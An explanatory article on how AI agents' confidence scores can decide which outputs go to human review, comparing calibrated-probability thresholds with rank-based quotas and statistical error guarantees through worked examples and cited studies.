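# Rank versus value of model confidence in routing outputs to human review

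## What does it mean to read confidence as a rank or as a probability?

AI agents are programs, built around a language model, that carry out tasks for people, such as answering customers, reviewing code, approving refunds and updating records. Some of their outputs are wrong, but checking every one by hand would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. A common approach is to give each output a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the output is more likely to be correct, and use it to decide which outputs take effect immediately and which go to a person first. Sending an output or a proposed action to a person instead of letting it take effect is called escalation, and the rule for deciding which ones to send is called an escalation policy.

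A review policy can use a model's confidence score in two ways. A literal policy treats the score as the probability that an output is correct and compares it with a fixed threshold, for example by sending every output below 95% to review. An ordinal policy uses only the order of the scores, for example by sending the day's thirty lowest-scoring outputs to review. If every score were halved, the ordinal policy would still select the same thirty outputs, but the literal policy would send every output to review.

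*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains its measurements with invented examples that illustrate both readings. In one, a software team reads confidence as a probability. Its agent looks for bugs in proposed code changes, and the team automatically blocks a change whenever the agent reports a bug with more than 85% confidence. After a month, the team finds that reports made at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, so dozens of good changes are stuck. In the other example, the team reads confidence as a rank and acts on the most confident half of the agent's predictions, giving the other half to people. This would work even if the percentages were badly off, provided the better predictions were in the top half.

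### Where the scores come from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability given the ones before it. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) points out that none of these numbers is the probability that the finished answer is correct. The confidence score has to come from a further step, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the options.

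The easiest confidence score to get is stated confidence, a number the model gives along with its answer when asked. This works with any model, including one that a company sells only as a remote service. An operator with access to the token probabilities can instead average them over the answer. Alves and Vermeersch take the geometric mean, so that a long answer doesn't score low merely for being long. A third source is agreement between repeated samples, measured by running the same question several times and taking the share of runs that give the most common answer. This takes more computation with each run, and somebody has to decide when two answers count as the same, since "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" differ only in wording. Finally, an operator can train a separate model on graded answers to predict which ones are correct, either from the text or from the language model's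 internal activations.

All of these can produce a number between 0 and 1, but only the trained correctness model is designed to estimate the probability that an answer is right. An average token probability measures how expected the wording was, and a vote share measures how repeatable the answer is. Even the correctness model's scores can all be too low because of a routine training choice, such as giving correct answers less weight because they are so common. Whether a given score can be read as a probability therefore has to be measured.

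### Calibration, ranking quality and an example of ten outputs

Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies: of the outputs scored 0.8, 80% are correct, and likewise at every other value. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the outputs into groups with similar scores, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

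ECE = Σ (share of outputs in the group) × |accuracy in the group − mean score in the group|

Ranking quality, which many papers call discrimination, is how well the scores rank correct outputs above wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

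Coverage is the share of outputs accepted without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those outputs. A stricter threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if the confidence scores tend to rank correct outputs above incorrect ones.

Suppose two agents produce the same ten outputs, seven of them correct. Agent A gives every output a confidence of 0.7. Agent B gives each correct output 0.99 and each wrong one 0.95.

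Agent A is perfectly calibrated. All its outputs score 0.7 and 70% of them are correct, so its ECE is 0. But its scores can't rank outputs. There are 7 × 3 = 21 ways to pair a correct output with a wrong one, and every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Agent B gives the correct output the higher score in all 21 pairs, so its AUROC is 1. But it is badly calibrated, because its outputs at 0.95 are never correct. With outputs grouped by exact score, its ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.292.

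(The grouping matters a little. With ten equal bins from 0 to 1, a common choice, both of B's values land in the top bin, where the mean score is 0.978 and the accuracy 0.7, and the ECE comes out as 0.278. Lin and colleagues warn that on real data the choice of bins can change which method looks best.)

If the operator reads the scores literally and reviews everything below 95%, all ten of A's outputs go to a person. None of B's do, because its lowest score is exactly 0.95, so B's coverage is 100%, its selective risk is 30%, and three wrong outputs take effect. The operator could instead set a review quota, a fixed number of outputs that humans check, and send them the three with the lowest scores. With B, those are exactly the three wrong outputs, so selective risk falls to zero. A's scores are all tied, so the operator has to pick three at random. On average, this catches 0.9 errors and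 leaves a 30% error rate among accepted outputs, the same as with no score at all.

Agent A's score doesn't help in choosing between individual outputs, but it is still useful for estimating the total number of errors. It implies 300 errors in the next thousand similar outputs, which will be about right, while B's scores imply 22. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022), a study of image classifiers, lists this among the real uses of calibration, as a way to judge whether a system suits a whole body of data.

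An appendix to the same paper makes the general point that calibration and ranking are independent requirements, in the sense that a score can meet either one perfectly and fail the other. Agents A and B are the two extremes. However, if a score takes several values and is perfectly calibrated at each of them, it can't rank outputs backwards, because outputs with higher scores are correct more often. Perfect calibration therefore allows a useless ranking but rules out a harmful one. Perfect ranking doesn't restrict calibration in this way. B's scores could have been 0.02 and 0.01 and the AUROC would still be 1.

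### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

People who want one number for the quality of a score often use the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better and 0 is perfect. For the two agents:

- A: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21
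- B: 0.7 × (1 − 0.99)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.271

So A wins, although only B's outputs can be sorted into ones to accept and ones to check. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take the Brier score apart, and the parts explain this result. Let nₖ be the number of outputs that received the score pₖ, aₖ the share of those that were correct, a the overall accuracy and N the total number of outputs. Then

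Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (aₖ − pₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (aₖ − a)²
- uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

Reliability is a penalty, so despite its name, a high value is bad. It is similar to the ECE, but it averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy rather than the absolute gaps. Resolution is a credit for groups of outputs whose accuracy differs from the average. Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent is right.

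Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the decomposition in a few lines, where Murphy's own derivation was long, and shows what the terms mean. It compares three sets of scores for the same outputs: the original scores; a relabelled set, which replaces each score value with the share of outputs at that value that were correct; and a constant set, which gives every output the overall accuracy. Reliability is the Brier score of the original set minus that of the relabelled set, or how much relabelling would lower the Brier score. Resolution is the Brier score of the constant set minus that of the relabelled set, or how much better the relabelled scores do than the overall accuracy alone. Uncertainty is the Brier score of the constant set.

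For agent A, all three sets are identical because every score is already 0.7. Reliability and resolution are therefore both 0, and the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. For agent B, relabelling turns 0.99 into 1 and 0.95 into 0, which gives a Brier score of 0. Reliability is therefore the whole 0.271, resolution is the whole 0.21, and the sum is 0.271 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.271. B's entire Brier score comes from faulty labels, so changing two numbers removes it. Relabelling can't reduce A's score, because that score comes from a lack of information. The forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

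This is a reason to be careful about using the Brier score as a single grade. Rabanser and colleagues use one minus the Brier score as their overall measure of an agent's predictability because it rewards both good calibration and good ranking. To support this, they compare an agent that gives every output 70% confidence with one that gives correct outputs 95% and wrong ones 30%. If seven in ten outputs are correct, their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.029, where lower is better. But the second agent not only ranks outputs better, its confidence values are also roughly right as probabilities. If it gave correct outputs 99% and wrong ones 95%, it would rank them just as well but score 0.271, worse than the constant agent. The Brier score combines calibration and ranking errors, so an operator who cares about only one of them should measure it separately.

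The parts can also mislead if the bins are too coarse. If B's two values fall in one bin from 0.9 to 1, that bin's accuracy equals the overall accuracy, so B's measured resolution is zero, the same as A's. Lin and colleagues note that language models tend to state high, rounded confidences, so this could happen in practice.

### Why resolution is not the same as order

Resolution and ranking quality are different quantities, although they usually rise and fall together and the literature often treats them as one. Alves and Vermeersch describe the resolution term as the measure of discrimination. *Forecast verification*, the weather forecasters' online guide from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), lists resolution and discrimination as separate attributes but then says that the curve from which the AUROC is calculated measures resolution. A third agent illustrates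 the difference.

Agent C swaps B's two scores, giving 0.95 to the seven correct outputs and 0.99 to the three wrong ones. The accuracies at the two scores are still 1 and 0. Resolution is calculated from the squared distance between each accuracy and the average, so the result doesn't depend on which score has the higher accuracy. It is still 0.21, the maximum. The AUROC is 0 because every wrong output scores higher than every correct one.

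| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the seven correct outputs | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Score on the three wrong outputs | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ECE, grouped by exact score | 0 | 0.292 | 0.332 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.271 | 0.296 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.271 | 0.296 |
| Errors accepted when humans check the lowest three | 2.1 on average | 0 | 3 |

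With agent C, a review quota of three uses all three checks on correct outputs. Three of the seven accepted outputs are wrong, a selective risk of 43%, which is worse than choosing at random. C's scores still separate correct outputs from wrong ones, so anyone who knew the order was reversed could review the highest scores instead. JWGFVR's guide likewise credits a forecast system with resolution if it separates outcomes "even if the forecasts are wrong". But a policy of reviewing the lowest scores doesn't account for the reversal, and a correction method that preserves order can't undo it. The best order-preserving fit to C's scores gives every output 0.7, the same as agent A's scores.

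Resolution and AUROC also respond differently to the agent's accuracy. Resolution can never exceed uncertainty. An agent that is right 99% of the time has an uncertainty of 0.0099, so even a perfect ranking of its outputs has a resolution of only about 0.01, while its AUROC is still 1. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) noted that nobody had yet established a formal connection between the two measures. AUROC is the closer match to an ordinal policy because it stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the order.

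### The disagreement

Jaeger and colleagues argue that most selection doesn't require confidence scores to be probabilities. If a rule separates more confident cases from less confident ones without interpreting the raw values, only the ranking matters. To set an escalation policy, an operator can take a set of outputs with known answers, find the cut-off that would have filtered out 20% of them or left at most 5% errors, and apply it from then on. *READY or Not* (2026) takes the same position on agents in businesses, arguing that the score need only order the cases so that stricter acceptance removes the riskier ones first. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), which concerns the choice between a cheap and an expensive model, adds that an operator can rescale the scores and adjust the threshold to match without changing any routing decision. It also describes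 a calibrated router that cuts the bill by a factor of only about 1.12, despite a 25-fold price difference between the models, because it can't distinguish easy requests from hard ones.

Alves and Vermeersch observe that a gate treats a score as a probability of correctness, and that calibration justifies this. If the scores are calibrated and the policy accepts only outputs scored 0.95 or above, then on average at least 95% of the accepted outputs are correct. The operator can move the threshold to 0.9 or 0.99 and know what accuracy to expect without having to search for a cut-off again. Jaeger and colleagues concede that calibration is useful when a person has to interpret the cut-off itself. The argument for probabilities is stronger still when the threshold is set by comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a review.

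Both sides accept the arithmetic of agents A and B. The ordinal procedure also uses probabilities, because "at most 5% errors" is a frequency that the operator has measured on graded outputs and stored in the threshold rather than in the score. The two sides disagree about where to store that knowledge, and how reliable it remains in either place once the agent meets new inputs, its model changes, or somebody tries to manipulate the scores.

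## Which review decisions need a probability, and which need only an order?

Whether an operator needs probabilities depends on what review is meant to achieve. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare three aims: the lowest total cost, the fewest errors for a fixed amount of review, and the least review for a promised error rate. They prove that the best policy has the same form for all three. It ranks outputs by expected loss, accepts those below a threshold, reviews those above it, and chooses at random whether to review those exactly on it. A score that preserves this ranking is enough if the operator adjusts the threshold to match.

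If the aim is the lowest cost, the threshold depends only on the costs, so an operator with trustworthy probabilities can set it before grading any outputs. If the aim is to meet a review quota or a promised error rate, the threshold depends on the outputs. For simplicity, suppose that reviewers catch and correct every error in the outputs they check.

### The lowest cost

Suppose a review costs c, an error that takes effect costs e, and an output has probability p of being correct. Reviewing it costs c for certain. Accepting it costs nothing if it is correct and e if it is wrong, which is (1 − p) × e on average. Review is therefore cheaper when c < (1 − p) × e, or

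p < 1 − c/e

This is Chow's reject rule, which goes back to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) restates it for language-model agents. The paper's first theorem is that, with perfectly calibrated scores, 1 − c/e is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, where c is the cost of a review and e is the cost of an error. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 20, the threshold is 0.95.

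The table shows a hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs in three groups. The last column gives a second set of scores, which are too high but keep the groups in the same order.

| Probability of being correct | Outputs | Errors | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 6 | 0.997 |
| 0.90 | 250 | 25 | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 150 | 60 | 0.85 |

With calibrated scores, the 0.95 threshold sends the lower two groups to review. That makes 400 reviews and lets 6 errors through, for a total cost of 400 + 6 × 20 = 520. With the inflated scores, the middle group clears the threshold, so there are only 150 reviews, but 31 errors get through and the total cost rises to 150 + 31 × 20 = 770. The AUROC is the same for both sets of scores, so the extra 250 comes entirely from treating the inflated scores as probabilities.

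The second theorem of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju covers the simplest kind of miscalibration, where every score is too high or too low by the same amount μ. By this theorem, expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. The policy escalates an output with true probability p when p + μ is below the threshold, or equivalently when p is below the threshold minus μ. If all scores are 0.03 too high, a threshold of 0.95 works like one of 0.92. An output with a true probability of 0.93 then scores 0.96 and takes effect at an expected cost of 1.4, when a review would have cost 1. If all scores are 0.03 too low, outputs with a true probability of 0.97 are reviewed at a cost of 1, when accepting them would have had an expected cost of 0.6.

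The proof also shows that a bias changes decisions only for outputs between the correct threshold and the shifted one. For outputs very close to the correct threshold, review and acceptance have nearly the same expected loss. If outputs are spread evenly over that range, doubling the bias doubles both the number of wrong decisions and the average loss from each, so the total loss is about four times as large. Small biases therefore add little loss. In the batch of 1,000, no output has a true probability between 0.90 and 0.99, so a constant bias from −0.04 to just under +0.05 wouldn't change any decision. The inflated scores do add loss, because the middle group's bias is 0.07, which is above that range. A literal policy needs scores to fall on the correct side of the threshold, but it doesn't need them to be perfectly calibrated everywhere.

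An operator can also minimise cost without treating the scores as probabilities, by trying many thresholds on graded outputs and keeping the one with the lowest average cost. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) does this for a guard that decides which of an agent's actions need human approval. Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and a language model gives the rest a risk score from 0 to 100. The paper calculates the average cost at a range of thresholds on 125 hand-labelled actions, such as a command that discards work nobody has backed up. It also uses these data to find a more cautious threshold, the one with the fewest false alarms among those that let no dangerous action through. If the costs change, the operator can recalculate both thresholds from the same labels.

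### When errors have different costs

This procedure works because one threshold suits every output. If the cost of an error varies, so does the threshold. For example, if an agent both writes replies to customers and issues refunds, a review might cost 1, a wrong reply 20 and a wrong refund 200. A reply then needs a 0.95 probability of being correct to skip review, and a refund needs 0.995.

Suppose a reviewer has time to check only one of two outputs, a reply with a 0.90 probability of being correct or a refund with a 0.98 probability. The expected loss is 0.10 × 20 = 2 for the reply and 0.02 × 200 = 4 for the refund, so the reviewer should check the refund, even though it is more likely to be correct. If the scores were inflated to 0.97 and 0.999, the expected losses would appear to be 0.6 and 0.2, and the reviewer would check the reply instead, although the order of the scores hasn't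 changed. A wrong refund causes ten times the loss of a wrong reply, so the operator has to know whether the refund is less than a tenth as likely to be wrong, which depends on the values of the probabilities as well as their order.

The operator can avoid reading confidence as a literal probability in two ways, but both need more data. If the stakes fall into a few fixed classes, the operator can grade a sample from each class and set a separate cut-off for it. This becomes impractical when stakes vary continuously, as refund amounts do. Alternatively, the operator can train a model to predict the loss instead of the chance of an error. Franc and colleagues prove that the ideal loss predictor ranks outputs correctly for all three aims, because their definition of expected loss already includes the stakes.

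DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that both costs are known and fixed, and they list this as a limitation. The limitation is substantial for Chow's rule because the threshold depends on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs 50 rather than 20, the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.98, and even perfectly calibrated scores can't be used to determine which threshold is right.

### A cost-based threshold in content moderation

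Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested a cost-based threshold on content moderation, using existing datasets rather than a live system. They had language models judge whether texts and short videos broke content rules, and trained a much simpler model to predict whether each judgement was correct. Its inputs were the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had called the evidence or the rule inconclusive. Cases went to a human when the predicted probability of a correct judgement was below the threshold.

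The team estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose over undetected mistakes. By these estimates, a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. Chow's rule would therefore give a threshold of 0.36, meaning that a review is worth its cost only if the judgement is more likely wrong than right. The team instead tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on held-out data, found that the cheapest was consistently near 0.5, and applied it unchanged to the test cases.

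For judgements of texts by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, the reported cost fell from $132 with the best simple confidence score to $38 with the trained one, and the number of reviews fell from 331 to 148, out of roughly 900 cases. Much of this could be due to better ranking, since the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93. With two other models, the position of the cut-off mattered more than the overall quality of the ranking. For the larger gpt-4o, the AUROC rose only from 0.905 to 0.906, but the cost still fell from $74 to $51 as reviews dropped from 275 to 151. For gemini-2.5-flash-lite on videos, the trained score's ranking was worse (0.68 against 0.75), but its cost was lower ($40 against $51) because it sent 20 cases to review instead of 90.

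The dollar figures come from a formula that adds the price of every missed error and subtracts the price of every caught one, so catching an error counts double. With calibrated scores, the threshold that minimises this formula is 1 − 0.64/2 = 0.68, not 0.36. The published results imply that an error cost about $0.94 and a review about $0.60. Adding only the costs of reviews and missed errors for gpt-4o-mini on texts gives roughly $125 for the trained score and over $200 for the best simple one. The trained score is still much better, but accepting everything would have cost $127, so review saved almost nothing.

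In the extended version of the study, Bachar and colleagues recalculate the costs with a review costing from 0.4 to 0.9 times as much as an error. They report the same broad pattern but keep the threshold fixed, whereas Chow's threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 over that range.

### A fixed review quota

Often the amount of review is fixed in advance. A team that can check 400 outputs a day, for example, has to choose which 400. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes this as the natural model when the cost of a review can't be specified precisely but processing speed is the bottleneck. The paper traces the problem to Chow's 1957 work.

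If all errors are equally harmful, only the order matters for choosing which outputs to review with a fixed number of reviews. Suppose a policy reviews an output with a 0.9 probability of being correct and accepts one with a 0.7 probability. Swapping them keeps the number of reviews the same and reduces the expected number of accepted errors by 0.2. The operator can keep making such swaps until the policy reviews only the lowest-ranked outputs, those least likely to be correct.

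An operator can also run a quota without graded outputs. At the end of the day, the operator sorts the batch by confidence score and sends the lowest 400 to review. If outputs have to be released as they arrive, the operator can find the score that cut off the bottom 40% of recent outputs and review any new output that falls below it.

A quota uses only the order of the confidence scores, so a better order directly means fewer errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, compared two confidence scores for the same image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was the classifier's highest output value. The second came from running the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the result varied. With the least confident 40% of images set aside, the error rate on the rest was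 about 10% with the first score and over 20% with the second.

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage, so it shows the results of all possible quotas. Many papers summarise it by the area under the curve, which Franc and colleagues interpret as the average selective risk when the coverage is picked at random. An operator who always reviews 40% of outputs should compare scores at that quota instead, because a score with a better average can still be worse there.

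In the batch of 1,000, a 40% quota selects the same 400 outputs with either set of scores and costs 520 both times. The inflated numbers do no harm. But the 40% had to come from somewhere, and other quotas would have cost more:

| Review quota | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 1,820 |
| 15% | 31 | 770 |
| 30% | 16 | 620 |
| 40% | 6 | 520 |
| 50% | 5 | 600 |
| Everything | 0 | 1,000 |

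Between 15% and 40% of the way through the queue, every ten reviews catch one error, so spending 10 on reviews saves 20. Beyond 40%, catching one error takes a hundred reviews. To stop at the right place, the operator has to know whether more or less than one in twenty of the next outputs are wrong. Calibrated scores give that error rate directly, but without them somebody has to grade a sample. If staffing sets the quota, the operator can use the same calculation to decide whether to hire more reviewers, since a team that stops at outputs with a 10% error rate could save more by reviewing further.

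The swap argument fails when stakes differ, as with the reply and the refund. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that under a limited budget, priority should depend on the chance of an error, its impact, the cost of the review and whether a reviewer can act on the error. Its evidence is modest. With 20% of outputs reviewed, ranking by review value did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another measure, but that result depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

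### A promised error rate

An operator may instead have to promise a customer or regulator that, say, at most 1% of the outputs accepted without review are wrong. The scores don't have to be probabilities for this either, but the operator needs a sample of graded outputs. Choosing the cut-off that gives a 1% error rate on that sample is too optimistic, because the error rate in a sample can be lower than the overall rate by chance, and trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that this happens for at least one of them.

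Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, corrects for both problems. In outline:

1. Pick outputs at random, excluding any used to train the score, and have people grade them. Sort them by score.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the graded outputs at or above it (n) and the errors among those (k).
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate. This is the rate b at which there would be only a probability δ of seeing k or fewer errors. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.
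4. If the search tries T thresholds, use δ/T instead of δ for each one.
5. Use the lowest threshold found whose bound is within the promised rate. If there is none, review everything.

The bound in the third step is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j outputs from n. With no errors, this reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For n = 300 and δ = 0.05, b is 0.99%. So finding no errors in 300 audited outputs bounds the error rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. A handy approximation for the error-free case is 3/n, known as the rule of three.

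Any errors in the sample raise the bound quickly. Three errors in 300 is an observed rate of 1%, but the bound is about 2.6%. Certifying 1% from 300 outputs therefore requires that none of them contain an error. The chance of that is only 5% if the true error rate is exactly 1%, and 74% if it is 0.1%. To certify a rate reliably, an operator needs a system whose true error rate is well below it.

The correction in the fourth step works because the chances of a misleading result at each threshold add up to at most δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of thresholds by repeatedly halving the sorted list, so 500 graded outputs require nine. If the chosen threshold accepts 300 of them without an error, the correction raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.7%, compared with 2.5% for a grid of 100 thresholds. *SIFT* (2026), which checks whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, still uses essentially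 this method, dividing δ by the number of candidates.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes another approach, which starts with a strict threshold and loosens it until the bound first exceeds the target. δ doesn't have to be divided among the tests, because their order is fixed and the search stops at the first failure. But to pass the first test with a 1% target, the starting threshold has to accept at least 299 graded outputs, even if none has an error. *Learn then Test* (2021) presents the general version, which treats every candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test.

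Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier that was 93.5% accurate. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it, and set the confidence level at 99.9%. With a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong. They note that the method needs only "coherent *ranking* rather than absolute probability values".

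The guarantee doesn't require a good ranking. If the scores were random, every threshold would have about the same error rate, so the method would either accept nearly everything or send nearly everything to review. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely the share of questions answered without review can vary between models. With a 10% error limit on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B could answer 85% of them, Llama-3.1-8B 70% and Gemma-3-4B only 29%. Gemma was also the least accurate of the three, with 22% errors when answering everything, so poor ranking is only part of the explanation.

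Their experiment also shows how easy it is to lose the guarantee. The single threshold broke the 10% limit in 9–11% of 500 random splits of the data, rather than in at most 5%. The paper attributes this to a loose confidence bound from a small sample of about 586 questions, but a loose upper bound should make the threshold safer. A likelier reason is that the method picks the best of 100 thresholds without dividing δ among them. Measuring the error rate on a test set of similar size would also add some apparent violations by chance.

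### A promise about the average

A limit of at most 5% errors applies to the average over accepted outputs, while Chow's threshold of at least a 95% chance of being correct applies to each output. In the batch of 1,000, the upper two groups together have 31 errors in 850 outputs, or 3.6%. A policy that minimises reviews can therefore accept both groups plus 32 outputs from the lowest group, where 40% are wrong, and stay within the limit. It reviews the other 118 outputs and accepts about 44 errors, for a total cost of 994, which is almost as much as reviewing everything and nearly twice as much as following Chow's rule. When the costs are known, a cost calculation is a better way to decide what to review than an error limit.

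The average can also hide differences between groups of users or tasks. Salem and colleagues therefore set thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions as well as overall, and divide δ among the groups. With Qwen3-4B, this method stayed within the limit in all 500 splits, but the share of questions it answered fell from 85% to 48%. Each additional guarantee needs its own graded outputs and leaves a smaller share of δ for the others.

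### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction methods also turn an arbitrary score into a guarantee by comparing new cases with graded ones. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes one example, KnowNo, a robot planner built on a language model. The model suggests several next actions and scores each one. The developers use instructions with known correct actions to set a score threshold, so that the actions above it include the correct one with a chosen probability. If only one action is above the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person for help. The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly miscalibrated, because it comes from the graded instructions.

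Conformal risk control extends this idea to other kinds of loss. As Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, explains, the original method works when making the threshold stricter can never increase the loss on any output. Suppose the loss is 1 for an output that is both accepted and wrong, and 0 otherwise. The operator then picks the lowest threshold for which

(accepted errors in the graded sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

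where α is the promised limit. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next output is an error. With 999 graded outputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine errors.

This guarantee is weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's in two ways. First, it limits accepted errors as a share of all outputs, including those sent to review. In the batch of 1,000, the 6 errors that get past Chow's threshold are 0.6% of all outputs but 1% of the accepted ones. Second, it holds on average over the graded samples the operator might have drawn, so some samples can produce a threshold that is too loose as long as others make up for it. The bound with 95% confidence instead limits how often the threshold is too loose. The terminology can be confusing because Salem and colleagues call their method conformal risk control even though it uses confidence bounds of this kind.

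The original method can't directly control the error rate among accepted outputs, because a stricter threshold can make that rate worse. If 100 accepted outputs include 5 errors and the operator tightens the threshold so that 10 correct ones drop out, the error rate rises from 5% to 5.6%. Angelopoulos proves a new guarantee for this case. If the operator uses the lowest threshold with an observed error rate of at most α, the accuracy of accepted outputs is at least

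1 − α − 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

Here K is the largest number of places the threshold would move in the ranking if one graded output were removed, and E[K] is its expected value. With α at 5%, 999 graded outputs and an E[K] of 5, the guaranteed accuracy is about 94% instead of 95%. K tends to be small when the score ranks outputs well, because the error rate then crosses the target cleanly. If the error rate stays close to the target over a long stretch of the ranking, removing one output can move the threshold a long way. A better order therefore improves the guarantee as well as coverage.

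*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies conformal methods to a whole system rather than to individual outputs. The system answers each question several times, and its reliability level is roughly the share of graded questions on which its most common answer is acceptable. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics, this level is 94.6%. The level is only an estimate, and one based on a single graded sample overestimates the true accuracy 40–47% of the time. Mouzouni therefore adds lower bounds with 95% confidence, which are 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the estimates.

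### Audited and future outputs have to be exchangeable

All of these guarantees depend on the graded outputs resembling later ones. Conformal methods formally require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the graded and future outputs together wouldn't change their joint probability distribution. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the slightly stronger assumption that all outputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Either condition can fail when the inputs change.

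It can also fail on the first day if the operator reuses the grades that reviewers produce in their normal work, because reviewers see only the outputs that the policy escalates. In the batch of 1,000, they would grade the 400 outputs below the threshold and none of the 600 above it, which are the outputs the promise covers. The operator needs an audit sample, a set of outputs picked at random for checking, regardless of score. To check only the accepted outputs, the operator can draw the whole sample at random from above the threshold.

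Calibrated scores still require such a sample. Someone had to compare the scores with graded outputs to establish that 0.95 means a 95% chance of being correct, and relying on that comparison also means assuming that future outputs will be like past ones.

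## What changes when reviewers make mistakes and run out of time?

The thresholds so far assume that reviewers correct every error they see. Suppose instead that a reviewed output still ends up wrong with probability r, either because the reviewer missed an error or because they changed something that was right. As before, a review costs c, an error costs e, and the output has probability p of being correct. Accepting it still costs (1 − p) × e on average, but reviewing it now costs c + r × e. Review is cheaper when

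p < 1 − c/e − r

With a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 20, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.92 if r is 3%, and to 0.89 if r is 6%. An output with a 0.90 probability of being correct is therefore worth reviewing if r is 3% but not if r is 6%.

In the previous section's batch of 1,000 outputs, 600 had a 0.99 probability of being correct, 250 had 0.90 and 150 had 0.60. If r is 6%, the total cost is 950 when only the 0.60 group is reviewed and 1,000 when the 0.90 group is reviewed too. Reviewing everything costs 2,200, more than the 1,820 cost of reviewing nothing.

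If r is the same for every output, the operator can lower the threshold, and the order of the scores is still enough to decide which outputs to review first. The order is not enough when reviewers are better at reviewing some outputs than others.

### When the least confident output should skip review

Suppose a reviewer has time to check only one of two outputs, and an error in either would do equal harm. The first interprets an ambiguous request and has a 60% chance of being correct, but the reviewer has no more information than the agent and would also be right 60% of the time. The second calculates a refund and has an 85% chance of being correct, and the reviewer would get it right 98% of the time. Reviewing the interpretation wouldn't make it more likely to be correct, while reviewing the refund would cut its chance of error from 15% to 2%. The refund should therefore go to the reviewer,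 even though the agent is more confident in it.

In general, if q = 1 − r is the probability that the result is correct after review, the gain from review is q − p. An operator with a fixed quota should review the outputs with the largest gains. As when some errors are worse than others, this depends on the values of p as well as their order, so the agent's probability and the reviewer's have to be on the same scale. Suppose one output has p = 0.60 and q = 0.90, and another has p = 0.80 and q = 0.99. The gains are 0.30 and 0.19, so the first should go to review. If the agent's scores were inflated to 0.85 and 0.90, the gains would appear to be 0.05 and 0.09, and the operator would review the second instead.

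The operator could instead train a model to predict the gain directly and use only the order of its predictions. However, the training data would have to include the agent's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer for each case.

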